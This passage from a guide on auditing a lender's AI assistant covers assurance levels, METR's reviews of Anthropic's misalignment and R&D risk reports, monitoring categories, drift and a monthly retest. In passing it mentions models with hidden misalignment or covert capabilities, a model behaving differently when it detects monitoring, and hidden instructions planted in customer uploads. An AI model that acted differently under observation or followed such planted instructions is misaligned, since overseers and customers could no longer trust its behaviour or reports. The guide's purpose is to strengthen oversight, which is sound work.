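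A limited assurance conclusion, which says that nothing came to the auditor's attention, is easy to misread. The auditor may have found no problems because there were none, or because she only spent two days on interviews and missed them. Readers should therefore read the summary of her work first. One report can also give both levels of assurance, for example reasonable assurance on the 50-euro cap and limited assurance on what the assistant tells customers about fees.

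Accountants also have standard ways to qualify a conclusion. If the only serious problem is refunds after uploads, the auditor can write that the lender complied "except for" those refunds. If the faults affect the whole system, she gives an adverse conclusion. If she couldn't get enough evidence to rule out faults that widespread, she declines to give a conclusion.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

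Limited and reasonable assurance mainly describe how much work stands behind a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues add a scale for frontier AI that puts more weight on how far the auditor has to trust the company. It has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Reliance on the company's honesty | Access and scope | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy. The auditor takes much of what the company provides on trust | Some non-public information, mainly about one system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
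| AAL-2 | Less. She depends less on the company's statements | More non-public information, and risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Little. She takes fewer assumptions for granted | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | None on important points. She can rule out significant deception | The deepest access, with the same broad scope | Not yet feasible |

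An auditor's access can extend to training processes and to records of how the company uses its computing power. How much access the auditor needs depends on the level and the audit's scope.

The lender isn't a frontier developer, but the scale is still useful because its partner bank might ask whether the audit would catch deception. Suppose the lender's engineers switch on a stricter reply filter for the week of the audit. An auditor who tests the assistant that week and believes what the engineers tell her will miss the change. If she also reads the configuration history and compares her results with last month's real conversations, she'll probably catch it. But if the engineers have rewritten the history and the logs, she would need evidence they can't alter.

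Most audits of an assistant don't need to defend against a conspiracy of that kind. The report should still state what the auditor took on trust, because "AAL-1" or "limited assurance" will mean little to a bank's risk manager.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

The non-profit METR published a good example of a bounded conclusion in October 2026. Anthropic had argued in its August risk report that catastrophic risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, was low for its models as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

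They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. These two judgements are compatible. The lender's auditor might likewise believe that few people have tried to trick the refund tool, but find that the lender would never notice if they did.

How long an audit's conclusion stays valid depends partly on the reasons for it. Anthropic based its case on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others concern the chance of hidden misalignment and the measures against it. If the conclusion depends mainly on limited capability, a more capable model removes the main reason for it. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A conclusion based on tested safeguards would be more likely to hold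 for the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledge that their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. That version included examples missing from the public one, and these examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to be published. But a veto is a bad term for an audit contract, because readers see only the reviews that the company didn't block.

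*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which includes both the criticism and the conclusion. A press release that gave only the conclusion would be accurate but misleading, so an audit contract should require anyone who quotes the conclusion to quote its limits too.

### More access, less to publish

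A few days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access. The company would let outsiders see confidential information and publish reasoned conclusions, instead of publishing everything relevant to safety itself.

The first results came in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave readers the evaluators' main conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, to keep it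 from other AI developers.

METR was allowed to say so, and published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its earlier review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. The lender's auditor could adopt both practices with almost no extra work.

Researchers disagree about whether outsiders should accept a conclusion they can't check. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence as they can. Cotra, who has worked on METR investigations, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify anyway, so the field first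 needs more evidence. She says publishing it would let other companies copy what works, outside scientists join in, and everyone judge the evaluators themselves. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff make complete openness impossible.

Her third reason is the strongest, and it also applies to the lender. A bank that reads "three false statements in 300 fee conversations" can work out the uncertainty, but it can do nothing with "satisfactory". The lender's claims are also much easier to verify than a claim about losing control of AI, because the auditor can check them against a fee table. She should publish her counts and methods but withhold customers' data and any attack document that still works.

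### What to watch after the audit

Once the auditor has left, the lender has to find out for itself whether her results still hold. It can turn the six kinds of monitoring that Rao and colleagues distinguish into measurements:

| Category | What the lender could measure | A difficulty Rao and colleagues record |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The share of fee conversations with a false statement | Deciding what counts as normal, and getting correct answers to compare with |
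| Operations | Delays, failed payments and cost per conversation | Logs sit on several companies' servers |
| Human factors | How often customers give up and ask for a person | Surveys tend to attract unhappy users |
| Security | Uploads with hidden instructions | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether new customers learn that they're talking to AI | The rules keep changing and differ between places |
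| Large-scale effects | Missed payments after a wrong answer | Incident logs can miss small harms spread over thousands of people |

Rao and colleagues drafted the categories from an initial 23 papers, with some help from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, where participants discussed what to monitor and what hinders monitoring. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme. The collection grew to 87 papers as participants suggested more and the team followed up citations.

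This method is good for finding out what practitioners worry about. It can't show how often each problem occurs, because the participants and papers aren't a random sample. The search for papers also ended in June 2025, a long time ago in this field.

The most basic gap Rao and colleagues record is a lack of trusted guidelines on what to monitor and how. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody detected an anomaly. Companies also share information poorly, so a developer may not know how customers use its model, and a deployer may not know what changed inside it. Human factors came up relatively more in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that research neglects the subject. This gives the lender a reason to monitor the people who review refunds as closely as it monitors the model.

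There is no agreement on how often to monitor or what should trigger a new evaluation. The lender and its auditor have to decide both themselves, preferably before the auditor signs the report.

### Conditions that end a conclusion

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to carry validity conditions, the assumptions under which it holds. If an important assumption fails, the finding should lapse automatically, without waiting for the next audit. For the assistant, the conditions might look like this:

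| Change | What lapses | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Failure rates for fees and hidden instructions | The fee test and the attacks |
| A new tool, such as one that changes addresses | The conclusion on what a successful attack can do | The permission tests, with the new tool |
| A new data source, such as letters from debt collectors | The conclusion on hidden instructions | Attacks through that source |
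| A new user group, such as small businesses | The failure rate for fees | The fee test, with a sample from that group |
| A serious incident | Every conclusion it contradicts | The tests that should have caught it, and a search for similar cases |

Voiding the whole report for every new model version would be wasteful. The payment software's limits, for example, don't depend on the model, so that part of the report stays valid until someone changes the payment software.

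The conditions also have to be easy to check. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines a February 2026 report in which Anthropic's argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. That boundary is useful, but someone has to decide what "less capable" means, since a model can be weaker overall and stronger at one dangerous task. Checking that the version number in the log matches the tested version requires no such judgment, and a program can do it every minute.

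**Drift** is harder to catch because no single event signals it. Suppose the assistant still fails in 0.5% of conversations without an upload and 4% of those with one. If customers get used to the feature and the share of conversations with an upload rises from 20% to 35%, the overall failure rate rises from 1.2% to about 1.7%, even though nobody has changed the assistant.

The lender can spot this kind of drift early by counting uploads each week, without grading any replies. It could also track languages, topics and the length of conversations. These counts won't show when the right answers to the same questions change, as they do when the lender introduces new fees, so someone has to keep grading replies. The report should also have an expiry date, perhaps a year after the tests, in case a slow change doesn't trigger any of the other conditions.

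### A monthly retest

The lender could grade 300 randomly chosen fee conversations each month. If earlier testing put the normal failure rate at 1%, a typical month would have about three failures. The number will vary by chance, so the lender needs to decide in advance how many failures should raise an alarm.

With *n* conversations and a failure rate of *p*, the chance of exactly *k* failures is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* conversations from *n*. Adding up the chances from the alarm level upwards gives these results for 300 conversations:

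| Alarm at | False alarm if the rate is still 1% | Alarm if the rate is 2% | Alarm if the rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failures | 18% of months | 72% | 95% |
| 8 failures | 1% of months | 25% | 68% |
| 10 failures | 0.1% of months | 8% | 41% |

Eight is a sensible alarm threshold. It gives a false alarm about once in seven years and detects a rise to 3% in about two out of every three months. A threshold of five would detect nearly every such rise, but it would also give about two false alarms a year, and staff might stop taking the alarm seriously.

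If 20,000 conversations a month mention fees, a rise from 1% to 3% means 400 more customers get a false answer each month. The alarm has about a 10% chance of missing the rise two months in a row. A larger sample of 600 conversations, with the alarm set at 13 failures, would catch a rise to 3% about nine times in ten and still keep false alarms below 1%.

The test often misses a smaller rise, so the lender could also raise an alarm when the last three months total 17 failures in 900 conversations. If the rate has been 2% throughout those months, this catches the rise more than six times in ten, compared with one in four for a single month. Using both alarms slightly increases the number of false alarms.

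All of these figures assume that the normal rate is 1%. If the lender got that figure from three failures in 300 conversations, the true rate could easily have been 2% from the start, and the alarm at eight failures would go off in a quarter of months even if nothing had changed. The lender should put more effort into measuring the starting rate than into any one monthly test.

An alarm can go off even if the assistant hasn't got worse, so the lending specialist should read the failed conversations first. If six of the eight involve the same bank holiday, the cause is obvious. If they have nothing in common, the lender can grade another 300 conversations straight away. Until it has an answer, it should suspend the conclusion on fees.

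### Cost and privacy

At two minutes per conversation, the monthly retest takes ten hours. That is little work compared with the harm of misinforming 400 customers, but the lender also has to repeat attacks, watch its refund reviewers and check the logs. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that keeping people involved adds to that cost.

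Brundage and colleagues would automatically monitor things that change quickly, hold reviews after major events, and periodically do deep assessments of slower things such as governance. The lender could have a program track refunds, uploads and version numbers all day, pay a person to grade conversations once a month, and bring the auditor back once a year.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the lending specialist would read 3,600 customers' conversations a year, some with payslips attached. The lender can replace names and account numbers first, but she still needs the fees, dates and sometimes the payslip. A few such details may be enough to identify someone.

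Totals protect customers' privacy better than transcripts, but they leave out what the failures have in common. "Three failures in October" doesn't show that all three customers had two loans. Rao and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". A reasonable compromise is for a program to produce totals from every conversation and for a person to read only the monthly sample and the cases that triggered an alarm. The lender could delete the readable copies once it has closed the findings and keep the counts for comparison.

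Privacy can also make a fault harder to repair. If a new model version causes false answers, the supplier will want to see the conversations, but the law or the lender's promises to customers may forbid sending them. The lender could instead write test conversations that show the same fault and send those.

### Who needs to know when a conclusion lapses

Someone at the lender must have the job of declaring a conclusion lapsed, and it shouldn't be the manager who launched the assistant. That person first tells whoever can switch off the refund tool or order a retest. The others to inform depend on what happened:

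- **The partner bank** and anyone else who received the report should hear about every lapse that affects a conclusion they rely on.
- **The auditor** needs to know if her name is still on a published summary.
- **The supplier** should hear about it if its model is a likely cause.
- **The certification body** must know if the change could affect the certified management system.
- **Customers** need a message if they received a wrong answer or have to do something, but not after every new model version.
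- **The authorities** come in where a law requires an incident report.

The contract with the auditor should set a deadline, such as two working days. The lender should also mark the old summary on its website, since a partner bank may find it there months later.

A lapsed conclusion isn't a failed one. It means that nobody currently knows whether the result still holds, and the notice should make that clear:

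> The conclusion on fee statements in the audit report of 30 October 2026 lapsed on 14 November, when the supplier replaced the model. The lender has no evidence that the assistant has become less accurate, but it has not yet tested the new version. The conclusion on the 50-euro limit still applies. The lender will publish the results of a new test by 28 November.
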